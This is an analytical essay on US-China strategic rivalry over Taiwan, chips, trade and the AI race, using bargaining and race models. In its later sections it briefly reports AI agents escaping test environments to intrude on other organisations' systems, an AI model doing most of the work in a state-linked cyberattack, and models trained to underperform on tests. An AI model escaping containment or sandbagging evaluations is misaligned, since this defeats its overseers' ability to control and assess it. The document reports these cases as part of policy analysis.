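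The United States, China and Taiwan have lived with a compromise for decades. Taiwan governs itself but has not declared independence, the United States arms it but does not recognise it as a state, and China claims the island but has not taken it by force. None of them likes this arrangement much, but so far each has preferred it to war.

### What nuclear weapons change

AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American stockpile at more than 5,000. China can deter an attack with its smaller arsenal because it keeps missiles in silos, on lorries and on submarines, and a handful that survived a first strike could destroy several American cities.

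In the model, nuclear retaliation makes the total losses from war larger than the prize. If each side's losses rose from 0.1 to 0.7, A could expect −0.1 from a war and B −0.3. Each side would then prefer any division of the prize to war, even one that gave it nothing.

The prospect of nuclear retaliation is a strong reason not to start a nuclear war, but it also makes the threat of one hard to believe. Each side may doubt that the other would risk losing a city such as Los Angeles or Shanghai over Taiwan. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states can instead threaten to let a crisis escalate beyond their control. A clash between American and Chinese forces can raise the chance of nuclear war even if neither leader chooses it.

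Nuclear weapons discourage small wars less than large ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that if both sides feel sure neither will use nuclear weapons, they may feel freer to fight without them. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, although both sides in each conflict had nuclear weapons. Both conflicts stayed limited, but one over Taiwan, an island of 23 million people, might not.

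Even a conventional war over Taiwan would be very destructive. For a study published in 2023, CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times, without nuclear weapons. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China lost much of its navy. The result depended on assumptions that nobody can test in advance, such as whether Japan would let American forces fight from its bases, so each government could in good faith rate its own chances higher than the other would.

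On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin endorsed a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date, and announced no arms-control talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. China refuses to join three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Fear of retaliation restrains the three governments, since no treaty now limits how many weapons they have.

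### What a war over Taiwan would cost

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics, Bloomberg's research arm, estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion in its first year. It also modelled a Chinese blockade without a war. The table shows the estimated loss of output.

| | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | about 10% | 40% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
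| Blockade | 5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 3.3% |

The war estimate assumes that China invades, the United States joins in and the fighting stays local. It also assumes that the world loses Taiwan's chips, shipping in the region suffers, financial markets fall, and the United States and its allies cut much of their trade with China. Those trade cuts account for much of China's estimated loss. China would lose far less if Europe or Japan kept trading with it, so how much its leaders expect to lose depends on how united they expect American allies to be.

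Rhodium Group's December 2022 estimate is much smaller, at a little over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, because it covers only a blockade that stops Taiwan's trade with the world and excludes sanctions and any military response. Companies that need Taiwanese chips would account for most of the loss, up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue.

Taiwan matters so much because of TSMC, but Taiwan's share of the industry depends on what one counts. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC earned 71% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025, including revenue from simple chips for cars and household appliances. For processors made with technology labelled below 10 nanometres, a study for the American chip industry put Taiwan's share of world capacity at 69% in 2022, with the rest in South Korea. An earlier study for the same group, which people still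 quote, put Taiwan's share at 92% in 2019.

Taiwan's share is higher for the best chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that Taiwan made 97% of "high-end" chips. That is roughly right for AI processors, almost all of which come from TSMC.

TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, and expects them eventually to hold about 30% of its most advanced capacity. The first factory already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though when production began in October 2025, the wafers still had to be packaged in Taiwan. The industry study projected that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity would fall to 47% by 2032. A war this decade would still cut off most of the world's new AI chips.

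Existing data centres would keep running, but Samsung and Intel could not quickly replace the lost chip supply, because a chip designed for one company's factory needs substantial redesign for another's.

### Do chips protect Taiwan or make it a target?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2001 for the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it from attack. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the term in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The shield could work by making China hesitate to destroy factories that its own electronics industry relies on, and by making the United States more likely to defend an island whose chips it needs.

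Others think chips give China a reason to attack. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-backed Chinese research institute, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia. But China would probably gain little from capturing the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that year that they could not operate after an invasion, because they need constant supplies of materials, spare parts and software from Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced machines remotely.

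In 2021, two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Carrying out the threat would prevent China from capturing the factories, but it would also ruin Taiwan's economy while the island was under attack. In 2023, after an American congressman mentioned the idea of the United States blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defence minister said its forces would not tolerate that.

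A better argument that China might risk conflict is that it might want to deny TSMC's factories to the United States rather than use them. Because of export controls, American companies get far more of TSMC's AI chips than Chinese companies do. If the factories stopped, the United States would lose more AI capacity than China would, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would become much more important. Each time the United States tightens the controls, China therefore has slightly less reason to keep TSMC intact.

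But that advantage would come with enormous economic losses for China. It still buys huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan for the phones, computers and machines it exports, and Bloomberg's estimate of its losses covers far more than chips. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the island's chip industry, and Beijing would still want Taiwan even if every advanced factory moved to Arizona. Chinese forces shelled Taiwanese-held islands in 1954 and 1958, and TSMC opened only in 1987.

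Chips protect Taiwan more than they endanger it, mainly because they give Washington a reason to care what happens to the island. Many Taiwanese worry that moving production to the United States will weaken that reason. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan supply the other half, arguing that this would leave Washington better able to defend the island. Taiwan's government rejected the proposal within days. Lutnick has a point, since a country that cannot build weapons or run its economy without Taiwan's chips is badly placed to fight a long war over the island. But new factories will not settle Taiwan's concern about whether the United States would still be willing to defend it.

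### Does trade keep the peace?

Norman Angell, a British writer, argued before the First World War that trade and finance had made conquest pointless because the conqueror would ruin itself too. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914, but they still went to war. The war did little to disprove Angell's argument, since he had claimed that war would be unprofitable, not that it was impossible.

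Later researchers tested the idea with data on many pairs of countries. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in the 1990s that countries that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri, measuring dependence differently, found that very close trading partners had more disputes. The question is hard to settle partly because trade and peace affect each other, since companies avoid investing where they expect a war.

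In Fearon's model, trade can help prevent war in two ways. It gives both sides more to lose from war, which widens the range of settlements they would both prefer to fighting. It can also reveal private information. If a leader keeps making a threat even as it drives investors away, the rival learns that the leader is serious. The political scientist Erik Gartzke and colleagues argued in 2001 that integrated economies give governments more of these costly but non-violent signals, and so fewer reasons to test one another by force.

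Realist scholars argue that dependence on trade makes a state vulnerable and gives it a reason to seize what it cannot be sure of buying. Dale Copeland, of the University of Virginia, reconciles much of the evidence on trade and war by arguing, in a 1996 article and a 2015 book, that leaders care less about how much they trade now than about how much they expect to trade later. In his account, dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue, and war when they expect a rival to cut them off.

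Suppose trade with a rival is worth 10 a year to a country, and losing it would cost 5 a year because factories built around it would stand idle. If leaders think there is a 90% chance that trade will continue, they expect to gain 8.5 a year from peace. If they think the chance is only 30%, they expect to lose 0.5 a year, even though present trade is the same.

Copeland's best-known example is Japan in 1941. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets that July and soon cut off oil exports. The Japanese navy had enough oil for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders chose to attack while they still had fuel, although many doubted that Japan could win a long war.

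China's position is much less desperate than Japan's was. A lack of advanced chips slows China's AI companies, but Japan's fleet could not have sailed without oil. China can also make weaker chips itself and improve them, whereas Japan had almost no oil to develop. Still, Copeland's theory implies that Washington should worry about how its controls affect Chinese leaders' expectations. A narrow ban on the best processors may do little harm to peace if Beijing expects other trade to continue, but it would be more dangerous as the first step towards a general embargo.

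Direct trade between the United States and China would be a weak deterrent to war on its own. Their goods trade fell from about $582 billion in 2024 to about $415 billion in 2025, roughly 1.4% of American output and 2% of China's. But a war would also threaten China's sales to American allies and the sea routes it uses for the rest of its trade. China exported about $3.8 trillion of goods in 2025.

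A war would also put investments at risk. China held a little under $700 billion of US government debt in late 2025, and in 2022 it saw Western governments freeze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. It has been reducing its holdings for years, which protects it from sanctions but also reduces the financial loss that is supposed to discourage a war.

### Do companies press for restraint?

Companies with customers or suppliers in both countries would lose heavily in a war, and they lobby against measures that disrupt their business. They have been better at winning exceptions than at changing policy.

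In June 2019 more than 600 American companies and trade groups, including Walmart, asked President Trump not to put tariffs on another $300 billion of Chinese goods. Trump postponed the tariffs, then imposed some of them that September. In April 2025, soon after American tariffs on most Chinese goods passed 100%, the administration exempted smartphones and computers, which helped Apple more than almost any other company. Nvidia also lobbied for and won an exception for its H200 chip, though Beijing then limited the exception's value.

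Pressure from companies works best when they can show immediate damage. Carmakers that were running out of rare-earth magnets in 2025 gave Washington a good reason to settle quickly with China. A company that warns of lost sales ten years from now is easier to ignore.

Companies also protect themselves by moving business out of China, which reduces their interest in good relations. Apple now assembles many of the iPhones it sells to Americans in India. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from about 20% in 2019 to 11% in 2024, mostly because the US government made it stop supplying Huawei. Other firms, such as Palantir, earn money from the rivalry. No single business lobby promotes peace with China, and Chinese companies cannot publicly oppose their government's policy on Taiwan.

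Companies usually don't get a say when governments believe that vital interests are at stake. David Lloyd George, Britain's finance minister in 1914, later recalled that the governor of the Bank of England had told him the City of London was totally opposed to entering the war, but Britain entered it within days. Today's technology companies have more to offer their governments than those bankers did, but their influence on export licences is poor evidence that they could stop a war over Taiwan.

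### The truce and the Trump–Xi meetings

The two governments have tried to limit their economic conflict. By April 2025 the United States had raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China had raised its own to 125%. At those rates much of the trade between them would have stopped. In May both governments cut the tariffs sharply for 90 days, and after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, they agreed to a one-year truce that also suspended both sides' newest export controls.

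Trump and Xi then met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, where officials could handle disputes. In Washington they extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They also supported lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but had not completed that deal by the end of the Shenzhen meeting.

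The two governments reached their firmest agreement on AI at the September meeting, where they announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The evidence for later claims is weaker, as the table shows.

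| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| AI dialogue | Next exchange by November | Planned for November |
| Military crises | Faster work on communication | The two sides will sign a memorandum |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump: both leaders favour them | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
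| Humans in military decisions | Bessent: the leaders agreed | Not in the official news agency's report of the meeting |

Even the agreed channel is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American lab's test and attacked a Chinese hospital, and Washington wanted to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But American officials would also need the company involved to report the incident promptly, which no agreement between two presidents can guarantee.

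According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. The Chinese government's English account of the November meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC after the Shenzhen meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as adding that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". On the same day, Trump told other leaders that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The phrase shows that Trump no longer rejects every limit on AI, but it commits neither country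 to any particular limit.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the call for human control of AI to Xi and does not report that Trump accepted it. It also reports that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. That has been American policy for decades, though Beijing would prefer Washington to say it opposes independence.

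Bessent described the military agreement on American television the next day but left its scope unclear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of AI not acting autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would affect drones that choose their own targets and missile defences that fire automatically. The second might cover little beyond the decision to start an attack, which neither army is known to have given to a machine. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

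Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer promise earlier, in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their own accounts. Neither promise allows inspections, and both would be very hard to check anyway, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a missile whether a person or a program will decide to launch it.

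The meetings address one of Fearon's problems, since leaders who talk regularly are less likely to misjudge each other. But talks help only when both sides are willing to hold them. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Either government can also make friendly statements whatever it intends, so they are little guide to what it would do over Taiwan. The truce is better evidence of restraint, because both governments gave up measures they could have used.

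The truce between the United States and China may not last. Washington announced its new limits on renting advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think those limits, the unfinished tariff deal and American politics will test the truce. The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the truce expires.

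### Why the rivalry takes other forms

The United States and China can both want to avoid a war and still want a larger share of power. In Fearon's example, A gains considerably if the settlement moves from 0.55 to 0.65, and B would still rather accept that than fight. Both sides therefore look for gains that hurt the rival, but not enough for it to go to war over them.

Export controls let a government compete without open conflict. They slow a rival's companies without killing anybody, and the government can tighten or relax them in small steps or trade them away later. It can also present them as ordinary rules for its own companies, which makes a military response look disproportionate. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States did not want to decouple from China, only to "de-risk".

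Espionage is attractive because much of what each side wants is information held by private companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese technology firms. A stolen design can save years of research, and governments have long punished spying without going to war over it. Spying can even make war less likely when it corrects a mistaken belief about the other side's strength.

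In cyber operations the attacker can often deny responsibility, and the victim may prefer not to reveal what it knows. Companies can be targets, and their products can be used in attacks against their will. In 2024 American officials accused Chinese hackers of breaking into several large American telephone companies, and in October 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps its national time. The following month Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had done most of the work itself.

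Governments also prepare for a war they hope to avoid. American agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of some energy, water and transport companies for at least five years. The group had stolen little of commercial value, and the agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denied involvement. If the agencies are right, Beijing may see this access as a way to discourage the United States from intervening over Taiwan. But the companies that find the intruders cannot tell whether they are there to deter the United States or to begin an attack.

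## How could competition between companies still lead to a crisis between states?

Neither Washington nor Beijing fully controls the balance of power that makes war unattractive to both, because private companies decide how fast AI improves, how much outsiders learn about it and how carefully anyone tests it. Companies could help cause a crisis by shifting power too quickly, keeping their strongest models secret, neglecting safety to stay ahead of competitors, or losing control of an AI system that then breaks into another country's computers.

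### Why a fast shift in power is dangerous

Fearon's basic model assumes that each side's chance of winning a war stays the same. If one side expects its chance to fall sharply, it may start a preventive war while it still has the advantage.

Suppose a rising state and a declining state have to divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 today and p2 tomorrow. Fighting would reduce the rising state's payoff by cR and the declining state's by cD. Whoever wins a war today takes both prizes.

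The declining state would expect 2(1 − p1) − cD from fighting today. If it waits, it can get at most 1 today, when the rising state concedes everything. Tomorrow the rising state could expect p2 − cR from a war and will accept nothing less, so the declining state can get at most 1 − p2 + cR. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2 − p2 + cR. The declining state does better by fighting today if p2 − 2p1 is greater than the total cost of war, cR + cD.

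The table compares two cases in which p2 is 0.8 and war costs each side 0.05.

| | p1 = 0.2 | p1 = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state fights today | 2 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 1.55 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.15 |
| Most it can get by waiting | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| p2 − 2p1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total cost of war | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Result | War | Peace |

When p1 is 0.2, both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's. The declining state would get 1.6 instead of the 1.55 it could expect from war today, and the rising state would get 0.4 instead of 0.35. But the rising state can't commit to this deal, because by tomorrow it could expect 0.75 from fighting and would have no reason to settle for 0.4. The declining state knows about this commitment problem, so it attacks today.

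War follows only if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles between one round of bargaining and the next. If the same rise takes many rounds, the rising state can usually offset each small shift with a concession. China's economy grew for decades without provoking an American attack. AI worries some strategists because it might improve much faster than an economy grows, especially if AI systems take over AI research.

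### Could AI shift power that much?

Nuclear weapons make the condition much harder to meet. If war would cost each side 0.7, the total is 1.4, and p2 − 2p1 can never be more than 1. But suppose the declining state believes that AI will soon let its rival fight without fear of retaliation. The rival's future cost of war, cR, then falls to zero, leaving only the declining state's cost of fighting today. If that cost is 0.7, p1 is 0.1 and p2 is 1, then p2 − 2p1 is 0.8, which is enough to cause a war.

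The risk of a crisis depends heavily on whether AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead might let one nuclear power disarm another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. It also reports that Fearon is doubtful, because he thinks the other side could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

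Fearon's view seems more likely for the next few years, since a country would have to find nearly every hidden missile at once and could lose a city through a single mistake. But leaders act on what they believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

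Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms and found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

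The two-period model may explain the second finding. A state that already has AGI may think that it can win easily now (a low p1 for its rival) but that the rival will soon catch up. A state without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent. American companies are ahead, so an AGI monopoly would probably be American, and Washington would be as tempted to attack as Beijing.

Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that the revised study lists four things that affect the risk: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage for whoever gets AGI first. Clark points out that warning leaders about powerful AI could itself make an attack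 more likely.

Chinese leaders may not currently believe that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* finds that this doubt seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. But it also predicts that Beijing will follow American progress closely, so one dramatic result could change minds quickly.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

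Washington could try to reassure Beijing that it would never use superior AI to threaten China's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains two difficulties with such a promise. First, a penalty for breaking it might look large now but trivial to a government with overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it has that power, and then break it. Second, intentions change. A president who means the promise may come to want more as more becomes possible, or may have a successor who does not mean it.

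Companies add to the problem because a rival state may not distinguish them from their government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Pentagon's later contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic gave them better grounds for this view. Anthropic's refusal to drop two of its limits was a weak reassurance, since the Pentagon soon had other suppliers.

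If Beijing is already unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would gain or exploit one, a promise that only modestly increases its confidence could be enough to make waiting better than fighting.

### Models that nobody outside can measure

Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than those they sold. A company may withhold a model because it is unsafe, too expensive to run or useful for building the next one. Foreign governments then have to guess what the model can do.

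Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo or a data centre, but not what a model inside the data centre has learned. A better training method can also make the same chips far more useful, and even developers' own tests measure a model's abilities imprecisely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that two governments could therefore disagree about the balance of power and both expect to win a war. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its military networks.

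Governments can overestimate a rival too. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but the United States had already begun a large build-up. AI companies make a similar mistake easier because they have reason to tell investors that extraordinary systems are close, and officials in Beijing can also read those claims.

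The American government may know little more. Its voluntary framework applies to models that companies are about to release, and does not clearly cover models they keep internal. In a crisis, the president might not be able to tell Xi Jinping truthfully what American companies have.

Secrecy worsens the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet the second condition almost completely, because a data centre built to run commercial coding assistants looks the same as one built to design weapons and could switch between the two uses overnight.

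A company can start a cycle of escalation between states for purely commercial reasons. If it orders more chips because its competitor did, officials in a rival country may see a growing threat, and their government may respond with export controls or state funding. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect between American controls and Chinese responses, and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. So far, China has responded mainly with controls on rare earths and limits on chip imports.

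Better verification could weaken the cycle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The processor could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the model. Opening the case would erase the secret keys inside, so nobody could use them to forge a report.

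Both governments would have to trust the design and the factories, and no such system is ready. Verifying the amount of compute would be easier than verifying the ability of the finished model, because a developer could train a model to do badly on tests. Petrie and colleagues call that a very difficult open problem.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race in 2013. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster equals its safety level.

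A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ and has chosen a safety level of s. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then equal that safety level. If it accepts second place, it gets (1 − e)s. It stays behind only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can stay ahead only if it keeps s at or below Δ/e.

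| Leader's margin (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0 | any above 0 | 0 | 100% |

The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure enmity or safety as a percentage. The model also leaves out laws, lawsuits and customers who avoid unsafe products, all of which discourage carelessness. But it explains why a race becomes more dangerous when the leaders are close together and dislike one another.

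An American lab's closest competitor is usually another American lab. A six-to-nine-month lead over China does little for safety if a domestic rival is six weeks behind. Tighter chip controls can lengthen a lab's lead over China without changing its lead over domestic rivals, which determines how long it spends on testing.

In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Openness could therefore make states less likely to misjudge each other but make companies race harder. This is a reason to verify how carefully a lab works as well as how strong its models are, because a company that sees its rival taking precautions has less need to cut its own.

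#### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

RAND warns that the United States and China could be in a prisoner's dilemma, like the companies ordering chips, if each fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, because if the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for, racing also brings a high risk of war, loss of control and damage to democracy. Each country would then prefer that both hold back, and would race only if it expected the other to.

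The table gives one country's value for each outcome, with 4 the best.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival races alone | 1 | 1 |

With the trust-dilemma values, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does better by not holding back, even if it is certain that its rival will. Verification can therefore solve a trust dilemma by itself, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties for cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of such games to look for stable outcomes between the two countries.

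The US and Chinese governments probably disagree about whether racing while the other holds back is better than mutual restraint. An official who thinks AI is mainly a source of exports and better weapons sees large gains from racing alone, while one who fears losing control of AI does not. Xi and Trump both now speak of guardrails, but neither has acted as if mutual restraint would be better than racing alone.

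### Could the labs agree to limits?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The labs would raise the limits over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In the race model, these limits would let the leader test carefully without losing its lead.

The limits need a common measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable.

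Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and can add abilities without improving its predictions. Labs might then keep to the limit while their models became just as dangerous.

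Antitrust law is another obstacle to a joint slowdown, because an agreement to delay better products could count as limiting output. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders already amounted to such an agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

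A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Labs have more freedom to share test methods or accident reports, because sharing these does not directly limit what anyone sells. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, most of the experts who answered in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

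The government could also sponsor an agreement between companies under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The act lets the president approve voluntary agreements and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies.

An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. It could still work while Chinese models remained well below its limit, which would give the two governments some months to negotiate a wider agreement. Once Chinese models approached the limit, every American lab would be under pressure to leave.

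### An intrusion that looks like an attack

In 2026 American labs disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and got into other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents did not cause a military crisis, but a similar one could if an agent reached a power grid or a military network in a rival country at a tense moment.

People have mistaken private intruders for a hostile state before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into hundreds of American military computers, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators soon traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel who had helped them. The government had time to investigate because the intruders did little damage.

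An AI agent could be harder to identify. It can try many methods at once, and Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. Even if investigators correctly traced an agent to an American lab, the Chinese government would still have to decide whether anyone had ordered the attack. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a company's actions only if it directed or controlled them. A lab with Pentagon contracts would have trouble proving that it had acted alone, particularly because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

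*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) multiplies the chances of each step to estimate how likely smaller wars are to draw in great powers. The same method can be applied to intrusions. Suppose that one intrusion in 100 reaches a sensitive foreign system, that one in 20 of those looks like a state attack during a tense period, and that governments fail to clear up one in ten of the resulting misunderstandings. One intrusion in 20,000 would then cause a crisis. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the risk depends on the number of poorly controlled agents running. At these rates, the risk would be very small with a handful of intrusions a year but not with thousands.

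Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War superpowers kept smaller conflicts from spreading partly because they could talk directly and had hours to decide. AI may leave less time. If each side's cyber defences respond automatically, the two sides could damage each other several times before any official used the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed in September.

This is the most plausible near-term route to a crisis, because it needs neither superintelligence nor a leader who wants war. It is probably also the easiest to contain, because governments have put up with years of deliberate hacking without going to war, and an accidental intrusion would usually do less harm.

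### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to deter any country from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. They argued that, because of the commitment problem, no state could trust a rival that had sole control of superintelligence, so each would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it finish. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. If every state expects sabotage, none will try to gain that control.

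"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give that rival dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a play on mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors.

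Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or believable enough. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several of their objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| AI improves in small steps, so there is no clear line to cross | Fully automated AI research is one, and deterrence can work with vague lines |
| A breakthrough could come too quickly to stop | Most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence |
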